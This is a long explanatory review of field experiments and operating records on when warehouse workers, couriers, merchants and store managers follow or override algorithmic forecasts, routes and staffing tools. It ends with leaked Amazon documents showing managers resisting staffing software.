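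Merchants' changes raised profit more on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, but did not measurably improve forecast accuracy for either. An employer who scores planners on accuracy alone could therefore conclude that some profitable adjustments were worthless. Most forecasting research nevertheless measures accuracy. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, for example, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six non-experimental studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products.

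Merchants may have lost money in one experiment and made it in the other because correcting an input leaves the algorithm to do the rest of the calculation, while overriding the output discards the whole calculation to fix one part of it. If so, a planner who hears that a customer is about to close should lower the forecast and let the software recalculate the order. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the software and the decisions at stake, and neither directly compared correcting inputs with overriding outputs.

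### Store managers and automatic replenishment

Store managers who order stock have less specialised knowledge of each product than merchants do, but they can see their own shelves. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, Xu and co-authors (2022) ran a field experiment in which software recommended to managers what to order and when. Managers kept postponing recommended orders and rushing to place orders that the software had not recommended. When they followed a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity.

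Managers also departed from the recommendations most when the algorithm was most precise and following it would have helped most. They were more inclined to comply when it was least precise and their own judgement was most valuable. The researchers call this the *compliance trap*. They suggest that managers trust themselves when demand is steady and the task looks easy, even though it is also easy for the software, and turn to the software when demand is erratic and forecasting is hard.

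This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from others. A manager who has to face customers when a shelf is empty may inflate orders as a precaution, whatever she thinks of the forecast. The finding agrees with Sele and Chugunova's result that monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. It is harder to reconcile with the car-parts experiments, where merchants did best on new products with little sales history. Perhaps the merchants had specific knowledge of those products that store managers lack when demand is erratic.

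The software could show managers how uncertain each recommendation is, so that they concentrate on the doubtful ones. This might backfire if managers already defer to the system whenever a decision looks difficult. A company could test this by showing the uncertainty to managers in a random half of its stores.

### When a machine seems to hand out the work

Warehouse pickers often have no say in which list of items they get. According to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, workers worry about fairness when a manager assigns the lists, because some involve heavier items or longer walks.

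Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, tested whether pickers would think better of an algorithm than of a person assigning their work. At the Alibaba warehouse they studied in 2019, workers normally took a printed list from a pile on a table. For 15 days, the study randomly assigned half of 50 pickers to receive their lists from a person and the other half to scan a bar code for lists from a machine that supposedly assigned them by algorithm. The same rule actually produced the lists for both groups.

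Pickers in the machine group rated the process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, a large difference. They also picked 17.9% more efficiently, or 15.6% after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics, the time of day and the work assigned. The effect lasted beyond the first day. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* adds that the researchers tracked nearly 4,500 lists, the workers were paid hourly, and those most sensitive to fairness improved the most.

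Fifty people is a small sample. A few unusually quick pickers in one group could noticeably change its average, however many lists each person completes. A second experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar main results, which makes a fluke less likely. In online experiments, Americans who imagined themselves as pickers also judged the algorithm fairer, though this is a much weaker test than an experiment with people doing the job.

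The machine in the experiment only handed out lists and did not set a rate, count idle minutes or issue warnings, so the result does not show that pickers welcome algorithmic management in general. The workers also rated the machine as fairer, although the underlying rule was identical. This trust could harm them elsewhere, because a picker who assumes that a machine has no favourites has little reason to query her lists, even if a badly designed rule keeps sending her to the heaviest aisle.

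The experiment also leaves out what a manager contributes when she actually chooses who gets which task. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, included this in an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where they randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. Here the lists themselves could differ, and replacing the managers cut the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. Managers had been using their discretion to match cases and analysts. The researchers also tested advice by attaching suggested completion dates to a random selection of cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points.

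Office cases vary more than pick lists, so a warehouse manager may have less to gain from carefully matching tasks to workers. But some pickers are short, some have a bad back and some are new, and a warehouse that assigns lists by a uniform rule doesn't use what a good supervisor knows about them.

### Giving people a little control

Another approach is to let the system make decisions but allow people to change them slightly. This idea draws heavily on laboratory experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, published in 2018 as *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants made forecasts, such as how well students would do on a standardised test, and earned more for being accurate. They chose between using their own judgement and using a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. People were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they performed better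 as a result. The size of the adjustment they were allowed to make mattered little.

For an employer, this suggests that giving workers a small, limited power to override a system can make them more willing to accept it, with little loss of accuracy. But participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were free to ignore the model, and a picker is not usually free to ignore her scanner. The benefit came from people who would otherwise have relied on their own, worse forecasts. Where workers must use the software, slight control is worthwhile only if it brings other benefits, such as better morale or decisions that draw on what the worker knows.

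Researchers at Hasselt University in Belgium tested a similarly modest form of control in a working warehouse. A central system normally tells each picker which order to do next, but in the version that De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues (2025) describe in *Is it good to have a choice?*, pickers chose from a small set of orders. The choice lets them use information that a central system often lacks. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy*, an account of the Hasselt experiments, gives the examples of a short picker sent to the top shelf and a picker with a fear of heights. Permanently assigning pickers to suitable orders would avoid such mismatches, but they dislike repetitive work, and it can strain their bodies.

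Eighteen permanent employees volunteered for the three-week experiment. Each worked both with and without the choice, so the researchers could compare each person's results under the two conditions. Job satisfaction and motivation rose when pickers could choose. Productivity, measured by order lines and pallets picked, stayed about the same. Measures of physical well-being, including heart rate, improved slightly but not by enough to rule out chance. The warehouse decided to keep the system.

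The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small loss of productivity. Volunteers may also like choice more than their colleagues do, and every participant knew which system they were using. Even so, the employer seems to have been satisfied with the results. De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues (2025), in *Sustained Success or Fading Spark?*, followed the system for six months in a real warehouse and found that its initial benefits persisted.

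The value of the choice also depends on which options are offered. De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting and integrating order picker preferences*, measured how quickly 165 people completed different picking tasks and how much they liked them, and fed the results into mathematical models of a warehouse. In the models, offering options selected for productivity cut the time to finish all the work by 8.4% compared with ordinary top-down assignment. Offering options selected to suit workers' tastes instead raised their average liking for their tasks by 6.8%. An employer can therefore steer the outcome through the options it offers, and pickers may resent this if they notice. In another laboratory study, with 30 logistics employees, participants wanted options tailored to them and also wanted to know how the system had selected those options.

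### Leading or following a robot

In some warehouses a mobile robot carries the crates while a person picks the goods. The company can have the picker lead the robot or follow it to each picking location. Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster compared these arrangements in a laboratory experiment, first reported in 2021 and published as *In control or under control?* (2026). People who led the robot were 8.3% more productive on average, while those who followed it made 0.66 fewer errors every 20 minutes.

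The speed result has had more attention than the errors. MHL News' *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024), for instance, reports only the 8.3% figure, from an article in *Harvard Business Review*. Whether leading is better depends on the consequences of a mistake, since two extra errors an hour may be tolerable for greetings cards but not for medicines.

*The impact of working with an automated guided vehicle on boredom* (Hosseini, Le Blanc and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger version with 352 Dutch students training for logistics jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each student to lead or follow a robot and to pick 77 or 231 products. A pick counted as correct only if both the product and the quantity were right. This time the leaders were more accurate, with 92.8% of picks correct compared with 86.4% for the followers. Almost all of the difference came from students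 with the heavier workload.

| Result | Workload | Following the robot | Leading the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct picks | 77 products | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| Correct picks | 231 products | 81.3% | 92.5% |
| Items not picked at all | 77 products | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Items not picked at all | 231 products | 11.9% | 1.2% |
| Boredom (scale of 1 to 5) | 77 products | 2.55 | 1.88 |
| Boredom (scale of 1 to 5) | 231 products | 2.17 | 1.89 |

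The followers' main problem was leaving items behind. The robot moved on only after a student confirmed the previous pick on the screen, so students who skipped an item had apparently confirmed it anyway. Busy followers seem to have kept up with the robot rather than checking the list. This closely resembles automation bias, although the experiment did not test for it.

It is less clear that control helped the leaders. They wore a phone that showed the next order as well as the current one, so they could plan ahead, while the followers read a tablet mounted on the robot. The leaders also had less control than they thought, because the researchers had programmed the robot's movements beforehand and everyone walked the same S-shaped route. Leading may therefore have helped because students felt responsible for the work, had better information, or both.

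The experiments reached opposite results on accuracy, and they are too different for one to cancel out the other. Earlier laboratory studies of warehouse work often had only 27 to 60 participants, which makes their results less precise. Hosseini and colleagues tested far more people, but for only nine to thirteen minutes each, and did not measure how long participants took. Most of the students in their study had never picked orders before.

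In a separate experiment, Pasparakis and colleagues found that working with a robot raised pickers' job satisfaction whether they led or followed, but raised it more when they followed. Following also improved their self-esteem. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, where the experiments began, the productivity advantage of leading depends on the picker's personality. A warehouse might do better to let each picker choose whether to lead or follow than to impose one arrangement on everyone.

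None of these experiments deliberately had the robot send people to the wrong place, so the results concern pace and attention more than the ability to spot and override a bad instruction.

### Learning, discipline and danger

Most of these experiments were too short to show how people learn. Alibaba's packing trial lasted two weeks, and because the company randomised orders rather than workers, a packer could get instructions from both algorithms in the same shift. Over a longer period, packers might learn which instructions to distrust and become better at overriding them, or they might stop thinking about box sizes and lose the skill, as Bainbridge would predict. De Lombaert (2025), in *Warehousing with a human touch*, warns that brief exposure can give a biased picture of a change to warehouse work. His team's six-month study is an exception, but it tracked satisfaction and productivity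 under a system that gave pickers a choice, and did not test whether they got better at catching the software's mistakes.

Fear of discipline is harder to study, because participants in an experiment usually have permission to do whatever the researchers are measuring. The Hasselt pickers volunteered, Hosseini's students earned course credits, and the merchants were using a power that came with their job. But a picker who expects a warning for a slow hour may follow an instruction she knows is wrong because following it is quicker than reporting it. This fear would suppress good and bad overrides alike, so if people in a warehouse hardly ever override the system, the reason could be that the software is excellent or that the staff are afraid.

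An experiment could help separate these explanations. On a random half of shifts, the employer would exclude time spent reporting or correcting errors from workers' rates, and tell them so. If workers then reported many more genuine errors, the rate had been discouraging them from reporting. The employer would have to keep the promise and workers would have to believe it, which may be the hardest part where earlier assurances have proved worthless.

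Almost no field experiment can test how people handle rare dangers. If an instruction were hazardous once in every 100,000 packages, even a trial as large as Alibaba's would include only about eight such cases, far too few to tell whether one group handled them better than the other. Researchers also cannot ethically create real hazards. They could stage false ones in a laboratory, such as a robot that seems about to hit someone, but participants who trust the researchers to keep them safe have less reason to stop the robot. They also have no delayed orders or angry supervisor to worry about if they do stop it.

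## Operating records: routes, picks and stock orders that people changed

Many delivery companies and retailers keep a record of what their software proposed and what people did. These records cover months or years of ordinary work and include people who would not volunteer for an experiment. Researchers can use them to count how often people changed a plan and to see who changed it, when, and on which tasks.

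The records do not show what would have happened if people had followed the automated decision. If a driver changes the order of her stops and finishes 20 minutes late, the log does not show how long the planned order would have taken that morning. Comparing her with drivers who kept to their plans does not reveal this either, because drivers may leave the plan mostly on bad days. Researchers therefore have to estimate the missing outcome, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

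### How often drivers leave the planned order

Li and Phillips (2018), in *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, analysed a year of deliveries by a large soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States. On 75.1% of 55,525 routes, the crew visited the stops in a different order from the planned one. This figure counts whole routes, so a crew that swapped two stops counts the same as one that ignored the plan. Later papers sometimes miscite it as three-quarters of deliveries.

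| | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | 7,644 | 47,881 |
| Average stops per route | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| Routes that left the planned order | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| Extra distance on those routes | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Extra distance averaged over all routes | about 5.5% | about 1.4% |

American crews changed the order much more often than Mexican crews, but this hardly lengthened their routes. The Mexican crews' changes added much more distance. The number of deviations is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do.

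Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations added no economic value, which goes further than their evidence supports. They measured distance in straight lines between stops, to separate the order of the stops from the choice of streets. A longer route can still be quicker, or reach a shop when somebody is there to sign for the crates. They also removed distribution centres and months in which the log showed no deviations, because they thought the data were probably wrong, so the 75% figure is too high if some of those crews did follow the plan.

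Their models were 71% accurate in Mexico and 84% accurate in the United States at predicting whether a crew would deviate, using only facts about the route, such as the postcodes it covered. In the United States, guessing "deviates" every time would have been right about 80% of the time, so the improvement there was small. Routes with more customers had more deviations and larger increases in distance. This could be because crews find long routes hard to plan in their heads, but long routes also have more customers who might be out.

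### What Shanghai couriers chose instead

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied 1.4 million deliveries by couriers for Cainiao, the company that ran the packing experiment. The records cover six months in Shanghai and list where each courier went and when, but do not include any route that an app proposed. The researchers also do not know what navigation help the couriers had, so they computed their own benchmark.

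First they trained a model on about 750,000 past trips to predict the speed between any two points at a given hour and weekday. Then, for each stop a courier made, they calculated the quickest order for the remaining deliveries and checked whether the courier's next stop was the first in that order. They treated any break of two hours or more as the start of a new route, and kept the 54,390 routes that had 3 to 19 stops because longer ones took too long to solve.

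Couriers went to the computed stop 47% of the time. The share was 65% when they had two parcels left and less than 30% when they had 14 or more. To find out what drew them elsewhere, the researchers used a *multinomial logit*, a standard model of how people choose among several options. It gives each remaining stop *j* a score *V* and assumes that the courier picks it with probability

P(*j*) = exp(*V*ⱼ) / [exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂) + … + exp(*V*ₙ)]

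The researchers estimated from the couriers' actual choices how much each feature of a stop adds to its score. Leaving out a very small effect of left turns, the result was roughly

*V* = 0.50 × (1 if it is the computed stop) – 1.27 × ln(distance) – 0.32 × ln(travel time) + 0.39 × (1 if it is on the outer edge of the remaining area)

All else equal, couriers were 1.65 times as likely to pick the computed stop as another one (exp(0.50) = 1.65). Distance mattered about four times as much as travel time, even though couriers are usually short of time. If the computed stop were 37% further away than an alternative in both distance and time, a courier would be equally likely to choose either. If it were twice as far on both measures, the courier would choose it only about 36% of the time. Couriers favored nearby stops more strongly when many parcels remained and during the evening rush hour.

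This preference appears to add a lot of travel time. The predicted travel time of the couriers' routes was a median of 54% and a mean of 91% above the computed optimum. The mean is higher because some routes were extremely inefficient, and new couriers had more of these. The median was nearly the same for couriers with more than 11 days of experience (54%) and newer ones (55%), but the mean was 83% for the more experienced couriers and 125% for the newer ones.

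These figures do not measure the time lost by overriding software, because a courier who followed the company's app exactly would still appear to deviate if the app's order differed from the researchers'. The benchmark also does not account for heavy parcels or priority customers, which the data do not identify. It probably underestimates how long its best route would take in practice, since an algorithm searching for the quickest order will favour trips whose length the speed model has underestimated. The speed model explained about 60% of the variation in new data, so such errors are possible.

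The study gives fairly good evidence against the defence that couriers were avoiding traffic missing from the model. If they had been, the routes predicted to be worst should have gone better than predicted, but Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found no such relationship. Saving fuel does not seem to explain the choices either, because couriers still favoured nearby stops when compared with a benchmark that minimised distance.

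The gap varies between studies. *When to Match* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which real delivery trips took an average of 21% longer than the computed optimum, a difference of only 3.8 minutes. It also points out that drivers who know the area may beat the computed time on small assignments by using shortcuts.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest showing couriers only two or three good choices for the next stop, though they say the idea needs an experiment. Limiting the options this way would prevent the worst routes, and it resembles the choice the Hasselt researchers gave pickers. But a courier who cannot see the other addresses cannot act on what she knows about them, for example that an office later in the list closes at five.

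### Treating drivers' routes as knowledge

Other researchers assume that experienced drivers know things that planning software does not take into account. A driver may avoid the streets around a school in the morning, or visit offices when somebody is there to take the parcel. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition to capture this kind of knowledge. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data set, which contains 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. A typical route had nearly 150 stops and took about eight hours.

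Amazon graded 6,112 of the routes as low, medium or high quality, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. Entrants trained their programs on these routes, then proposed an order of stops for 3,072 others, all of high quality, aiming to match the order the drivers had followed. A departure from the shortest route could be the right answer here, whereas the Shanghai study counted it as a loss.

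*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) reports that Amazon's drivers systematically departed from the quickest tour and grouped their stops by zone. A model that included rules about zones predicted their routes better than one based only on travel times between stops. Working through one zone at a time may well be sensible, since a driver can park once and walk to several doors.

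But the zones are Amazon's own planning areas, and the data do not include Amazon's planned order of stops. Drivers may have kept to the zones because their instructions did. If so, the competitors partly learned Amazon's existing planning method rather than the drivers' knowledge.

*Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing* (Dieter, Caron and Schryen, 2023) combines the two approaches using the same data. The system predicts the route a driver would take, then searches for a better one that differs from the prediction by no more than a set limit. A planner can set this limit low to keep routes familiar or high to give the software more freedom.

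Their neural network predicted the next customer correctly 79% of the time. A simple rule, going to the nearest customer in the same cluster, was right 76% of the time. Amazon's drivers therefore seem to have favoured nearby stops much as Shanghai's couriers did, at least within a zone, but this made their routes only slightly worse. When the researchers ignored delivery time windows, their software could improve on the predicted driver routes by only about 4%. When they penalised missed windows heavily, the improvement rose to about 28%, on a score that combined travel with early and late arrivals. Most of the gain came from small changes to the route.

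The 4% is not directly comparable with the 54% in Shanghai. Dieter and colleagues compared their results with predicted driver routes rather than actual ones, and on routes this long their software looks for a good route but can't guarantee the best one. Amazon's drivers may also have started from a good plan. Still, the contrast suggests that drivers' habits do less damage when the drivers work within well-designed zones, and more when customers expect delivery at particular times.

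The approach assumes that habits common to many drivers are worth copying because they probably reflect knowledge. Dieter and colleagues reason that many drivers share the same knowledge of local conditions, while personal preferences vary. The Shanghai results cast doubt on this, because preferring the nearest stop was a common habit and apparently made routes less efficient. Dieter and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a field test comparing routes driven under ordinary suggestions with routes driven under suggestions that take drivers' behaviour into account.

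### False delivery records

Workers sometimes record a deviation as something else. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev, 2025) examines delivery agents in India who recorded a failed attempt, with a reason such as "customer unavailable", without going to the address. The company's software flags such entries by comparing the stated reason with the agent's location and phone calls. Between June and November 2019, it flagged at least one entry for 98.3% of the 852 agents.

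Arora and colleagues report false entries for 1.77% of parcels, but their daily averages of 2.7 false entries and 63 parcels per agent imply about 4%. The software may also flag some honest entries, because location readings in India are often inaccurate and many addresses are loosely written.

Almost all the agents made false entries, so the job is a more likely explanation than a few dishonest workers. They could choose the order of their deliveries but had no real freedom to leave a parcel until the next day. Their app let them record such a parcel as "not attempted", but they seldom did because managers might reprimand them. They were sure to be reprimanded for a parcel with no entry, while a false entry might go unnoticed. At the end of the day, agents had to explain undelivered parcels in front of their colleagues. One described working 10 or 11 hours with no time to rest.

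The researchers treat the practice as misconduct rather than a way of coping with too much work. They estimate that each extra false entry reduced the agent's successful deliveries the next day by 0.625, or 1.6%, because she put more effort into the parcels she had lied about and less into the new ones. This estimate is fragile, because false entries had no detectable effect on next-day deliveries in a simple regression. The loss appeared only when the researchers used an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes the number of false entries but should not affect deliveries in any other way.

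The researchers used the number of false entries by the agent's colleagues over the previous week. When colleagues made more false entries, the agent made fewer, perhaps because she expected closer checks. The method fails if something else at the depot, such as a manager's sudden crackdown, affected both the colleagues' entries and the agent's deliveries. They allowed for differences between depots from week to week, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

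Their advice includes discussing misconduct openly at the daily meeting and moving agents to unfamiliar areas. They think it is unrealistic for managers to trust every report of a failed delivery. A milder option, which they did not test, would be to let each agent record a few parcels a day as "not attempted" without reprimand. Some agents would take advantage of this on easy days, but the company would find out which routes were too long, which it cannot learn when agents falsely record recipients as absent.

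### Pickers who leave the route

Pickers also deviate from their assigned routes. Earlier research on the reasons relied on interviews and simple descriptions of the data. In *Empirical analysis of factors contributing to deviations from routing guidelines*, Leroy, Caris and colleagues (2025) instead fitted a statistical model to two years of records from a case study, covering 2,448,000 picks. Such a model estimates how the chance of a deviation varies with the circumstances, while allowing for unexplained differences between groups such as individual pickers. An employer could use it to find the tasks on which pickers most often leave the route, but would need another method to work out what those deviations cost.

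Many warehouses can compute the shortest route for each pick list or use a rule of thumb, such as the S-shaped route through the aisles. Earlier simulations suggested that the shortest route is better even if pickers sometimes leave it. In *When practice catches up with planning*, De Lombaert, Leroy and colleagues (2026) tested this again in a more realistic simulated warehouse, pairing each rule of thumb with the storage arrangement that suits it best. There, the rules of thumb were a viable alternative to the shortest route.

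This result is plausible because a picker who leaves an S-shaped route can easily see how to rejoin it, while a computed route may make little sense after one missed turn. De Lombaert and colleagues add that earlier research found rules of thumb less mentally demanding. The result comes from a simulation, so it depends on how realistically the virtual pickers deviate. A warehouse that combines the S-shape with a poor storage arrangement could still lose time, even if its pickers follow the route exactly.

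### Store managers who moved orders to quieter days

People who change stock orders sometimes take account of costs that the software ignores. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) covers 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets of one chain. Software proposed each order, and managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones.

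The software might schedule six cases of cereal to arrive on Saturday, just before the shelf runs low, while the manager orders them for Wednesday because all her staff are at the tills on Saturday. The cereal then sits in the store for three extra days, which seems wasteful if the software counts the cost of holding stock but not the cost of unpacking it. In the study, managers' changes varied with things that affect unpacking, such as the size of a case relative to daily sales and the amount of shelf space. The researchers concluded that managers were improving on the system by considering handling costs in the store and the extra sales from fuller shelves, both of which the system left out.

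They then built a rule that adjusts the software's proposals as managers usually did. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. The rule draws on an old idea in management research, that experienced managers' decisions are sound on average but vary too much from day to day. A formula based on their past decisions can keep their good judgement without the inconsistency.

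In this case, the managers' overrides were most valuable for improving the software. Once the software accounts for busy Saturdays, the manager no longer has to correct every order by hand, though somebody still has to notice if the busy day changes. The managers' motives are also not entirely clear from the records. Van Donselaar and colleagues note that managers may have different incentives from the company. A manager might prefer quiet-day deliveries because they make her shift easier, and the company would still need to check that this is worth the extra stock.

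### Orders that people cut after running out

In a later study, *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä analysed 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals at three stores of an upmarket European chain. One employee in each store reviewed the software's proposals for each group of products. These employees were more likely to order less than the software proposed if the product had recently run out, a change that is hard to defend.

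Özdemir and Tenhiälä attribute this to *censorship bias*, the tendency to treat the visible part of the data as if it were all of it. Sales records leave out customers who came after a product sold out. Suppose people want 12 lasagnes a day and the store has 60 for the week. The lasagnes sell out after five days, so the store records sales of 60, although demand for the week was 84. The software extrapolates from the five days when lasagne was available and proposes 84 for the next week. The employee compares this with sales of 60, decides it is far too many and orders 65. The lasagnes run out again during the sixth day, and the recorded sales of 65 seem to confirm her decision.

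When the software proposed an order, employees cut it 20.7% of the time after a recent stockout and 14.6% of the time otherwise. After accounting for other causes of this gap, the researchers estimated that a recent stockout raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 percentage points. The average chance was 8.6% across all decisions, including those where the software proposed no order. *Anchoring* had a larger influence, as employees tended to judge a proposal by the size of past orders and cut it if it seemed unusually big.

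Cuts after a recent stockout were nevertheless more damaging. The estimated chance that the product would run out was 37% after such a cut, compared with 15% after a cut with no recent stockout. The bias explains only part of this gap. Judging by the coefficients in the researchers' model, more than two-thirds of it arises because a product that has just run out is more likely to run out again whatever anyone orders, and the rest comes from the extra harm of cutting at the wrong time.

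A company could respond by blocking only the cuts most prone to the bias. Özdemir and Tenhiälä tested this on records from two other stores, where employees had made 842 cuts, 154 of which led to a stockout. They calculated what would have happened under three rules.

| Rule | Cuts blocked | Blocked cuts that had led to a stockout | Change in profit from sales | Change in cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
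| Block cuts smaller than average | 549 | 111 (20%) | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Block cuts larger than average | 293 | 43 (15%) | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Block cuts after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 (40%) | +1.05% | +1.02% |

For these products, profit was on average 4.14 times the cost of holding stock, so a 1% rise in profit adds about four times as much money as a 1% rise in holding costs takes away. On that basis, blocking small cuts loses money. Blocking large cuts brings in about one and a half times what it costs, and blocking cuts after a recent stockout brings in more than four times what it costs. The last rule also blocks the fewest cuts, leaving 85% of the employees' cuts in place.

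Even this rule would have been wrong more often than right, since 77 of the 128 cuts it would have blocked had saved some stock without emptying the shelf. It is still worthwhile because a lost sale costs more than a spare ready meal. A stop button can likewise be worthwhile despite many false alarms.

These are calculations from past orders, and no employee's cut was blocked. If cuts were blocked, employees might cut the next order instead. Some customers who find no lasagne will buy the moussaka instead, and those stockouts cost less than the researchers assumed. The researchers suggest that a warning might be enough, which would leave the decision with an employee who may know, for instance, that the office across the road has closed for the summer. A company could try the warning in some stores and the block in others.

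### Missing information or a short-sighted rule

The managers who moved orders to quiet days and the employees who cut orders after a stockout had similar jobs and software. The managers were responding to handling work, which their software left out, while the employees were responding to low sales after a stockout, which the newer software should already have corrected for. When people often change a decision in the same way, it helps to check what the changes correlate with and whether the system already accounts for it. This can separate information deviations from complexity deviations when the log contains no reasons.

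By this test, the Shanghai couriers look short-sighted, because the computed benchmark already reflected how near each stop was. Experienced couriers gave distance slightly less weight than newcomers did and chose the computed stop slightly more often. This is weak evidence that couriers weren't using local knowledge, since the experienced ones should then have departed from the benchmark more than newcomers. The Amazon drivers are harder to classify until somebody compares their routes with the ones Amazon planned.

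When people override the software because it lacks information, a company can add that information, as van Donselaar and colleagues did with handling work. When people follow a short-sighted rule of thumb instead, the company can warn or block them in the circumstances where the rule does harm. But one person may do both on the same day. A courier might skip a stop because she knows the customer is out until noon, then drive to the nearest address out of habit, and the log would record both departures from the plan but not the reasons for them.

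Asking people for a reason each time would help if they can answer honestly. The Indian delivery agents had to give a reason for every failed delivery, and nearly all of them sometimes gave a false one because the true one could get them into trouble.

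## Amazon's staffing software and the managers who overrode it

In June and July 2026, Business Insider reported on leaked Amazon documents and messages from Slack, a workplace chat service, about software tools that decide where in a warehouse people work. Unlike records of routes and stock orders, which show what people changed but seldom why, the leak includes managers' reasons for resisting the tools. It does not include the results. Some managers ignored the tools, worked around them or asked engineers to turn them off. Amazon's planners responded by proposing to remove managers' choice over whether to use them.

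Outlets that relayed the reports differ on the source of the managers' remarks. BGR says Business Insider spoke with the managers, while *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a fuller account from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), attributes the remarks to Slack. The difference matters because a message sent to a colleague during a shift is less guarded than an interview but leaves out whatever the colleague already knew. The published accounts give no figures for how often managers overrode the software, or for how many packages left late with and without it, so the case can explain the disagreement without settling who was right.

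### Three staffing tools

DOPLERS calculates how many people each part of a building needs. Full Facility Load Balancing works during the shift, using package volumes, forecasts and other operating data. It rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

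Right Link Station records the check-ins of support staff. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) tests system for warehouse staff to track check-ins* calls it Right Station Link and describes a program that logs these workers' hours through wearable devices. Support roles account for about 85 million hours of work and $2.8 billion of Amazon's labour spending. Support work such as clearing empty totes produces few scans, so without such a tool the company has a poor record of who does it.

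The load-balancing pilot focused on Container Build, where workers load packages into carts for dispatch. Amazon justified the tool internally by citing its own reviews, which had found many warehouses missing their productivity targets while people stood at stations that had temporarily run out of work, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish account of the June report.

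The documents projected annual savings of nearly 7 million labour hours, the equivalent of more than 3,000 full-time jobs, and $193 million. That is about $28 for each hour saved, so the model probably valued the hours at ordinary labour cost. Amazon calls the figures inaccurate and says they came from hypothetical models rather than measured productivity. It is also unclear whether the projection subtracts anything for packages that a bad move would delay.

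### Ignored advice, hidden hours and a switch-off

Managers could ignore the recommendations as long as the software only advised them, and some did. Amazon acknowledged in an internal document that some sites also kept too many people in an area, exploited loopholes in the rules or hid hours by editing time records.

Hidden hours may distort the software's staffing plans more than open overrides do. Suppose ten people load 1,000 packages an hour, and the manager records two of them as working elsewhere. The records then show eight people loading 125 packages each, instead of ten loading 100. If the software plans from those records, it will allow eight people next time, and the manager will again be two short.

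Once Amazon began testing enforcement, managers could no longer rely on ignoring the software, so they escalated to the people who controlled it. IT之家 reports that one warehouse manager asked for it to be switched off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend enforcement temporarily. Other managers wanted Amazon to let site leaders switch the controls off themselves.

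Stopping enforcement first and explaining afterwards makes sense when packages are piling up, since Amazon can restore it just as quickly. But the request succeeded because somebody with authority was reading the channel during a test. If dozens of buildings used the software day and night, as Amazon planned, a manager might wait much longer for an answer. An on-site switch would avoid the wait, though some managers would probably use it to protect their own staffing levels.

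### What the managers thought the software got wrong

Several managers complained that the software recommended cutting staff after a brief fall in package volume. Moving a worker to another station is worthwhile only if the lull lasts long enough. Suppose a loader needs four minutes each way to walk between stations and sign in. She can do 22 minutes of work at the other station during a 30-minute lull and still be back in time, but if the lull lasts only six minutes, she does no useful work and returns two minutes late.

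A manager who knows that the packers upstream are about to return from their break can tell that a lull will be short, but software can tell this only if it has the break times. The software could still recheck every three minutes and avoid the problem if it accounted for the time lost in each move, or waited to see whether the lull continued.

Other managers said the software pulled people away from urgent work. One blamed the automatic moves for packages recirculating through the building instead of going through on the first attempt. Amazon should be able to check this from its own records by comparing how often packages recirculated on shifts with and without the automatic moves.

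Some complaints were about enforcement rather than the quality of the advice. Managers said they could not reassign idle workers, and that workers could not take on new tasks while separate systems synchronised. If software only advises, a manager can get around such a fault by telling an idle worker where to go. If the software enforces its decisions, the worker may have to wait until the systems synchronise, which is the waste the software was supposed to reduce.

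The best-known complaint is about differences between workers. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a manager who asked whether the software understood that Henry, at 6 foot 3 and 250 pounds, was "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and under 100 pounds. HuffPost takes "chasing" to mean chasing packages. If the software treats the two as interchangeable, it will sometimes assign an area less capacity than it calculated. The Peruvian experiment found a similar problem in office work, where replacing managers with an algorithm lost the benefit of matching people to cases.

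But the message also shows a danger of leaving the decision to managers, because it justifies the judgement by age and build and includes no record of how either person performs. Amazon could give the software performance records instead, but it would then need some limit on strain. Otherwise, the software might keep assigning Henry to the hardest job in the building because he is good at it.

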